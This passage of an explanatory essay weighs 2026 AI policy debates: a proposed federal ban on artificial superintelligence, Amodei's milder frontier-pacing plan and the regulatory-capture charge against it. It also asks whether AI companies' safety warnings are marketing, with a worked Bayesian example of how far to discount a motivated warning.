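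The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Superintelligence is a vague term, but a court would have to decide whether a particular program fits the definition, with prison sentences at stake. In November 2026 the magazine *Reason* warned in a headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban could be easier to define, as a list of forbidden activities, but AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so legislators would still have to decide how much help from AI to allow.

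In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a milder plan that would require frontier companies to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves.

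The charge of self-interest is plausible for some parts of the plan. A large company can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a small rival can, though rules that cover only frontier companies would spare most small ones. The waiting period is harder to explain this way. It would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, and competitors could use the time to catch up.

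### Whether the warnings are marketing

Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), describes company warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound worth investing in, and Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer, but he gives no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation.

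Warnings can also harm the companies that issue them. They supplied the case for a bill that would ban the companies' main goal and imprison offenders. According to The Next Web, the White House used national-security powers in June to force two of Anthropic's models offline. But an executive who expects Congress to reject a ban may see little danger in calling for caution, so what people gave up is more informative.

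Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value under the temporary ban on improving AI models that he has suggested might be needed. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said. The companies' record is mixed. OpenAI delayed a product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy that had applied regardless of what its competitors did, only a month after Amodei had warned of a serious challenge to civilisation.

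A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 10% that the danger is serious. If company staff would issue warnings 90% of the time when it is serious and 30% of the time when it isn't, hearing a warning should raise the reader's credence to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

If the hope of attracting investors would lead companies to issue warnings 80% of the time even without a serious danger, the same calculation puts the probability of danger at only 11%. The warning then barely raises the reader's estimate from 10%, but gives no reason to lower it. Readers need to apply this discount only to claims they take on trust. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on OpenAI's models, so whatever OpenAI hoped to gain from its warnings doesn't change the weight those results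 deserve.
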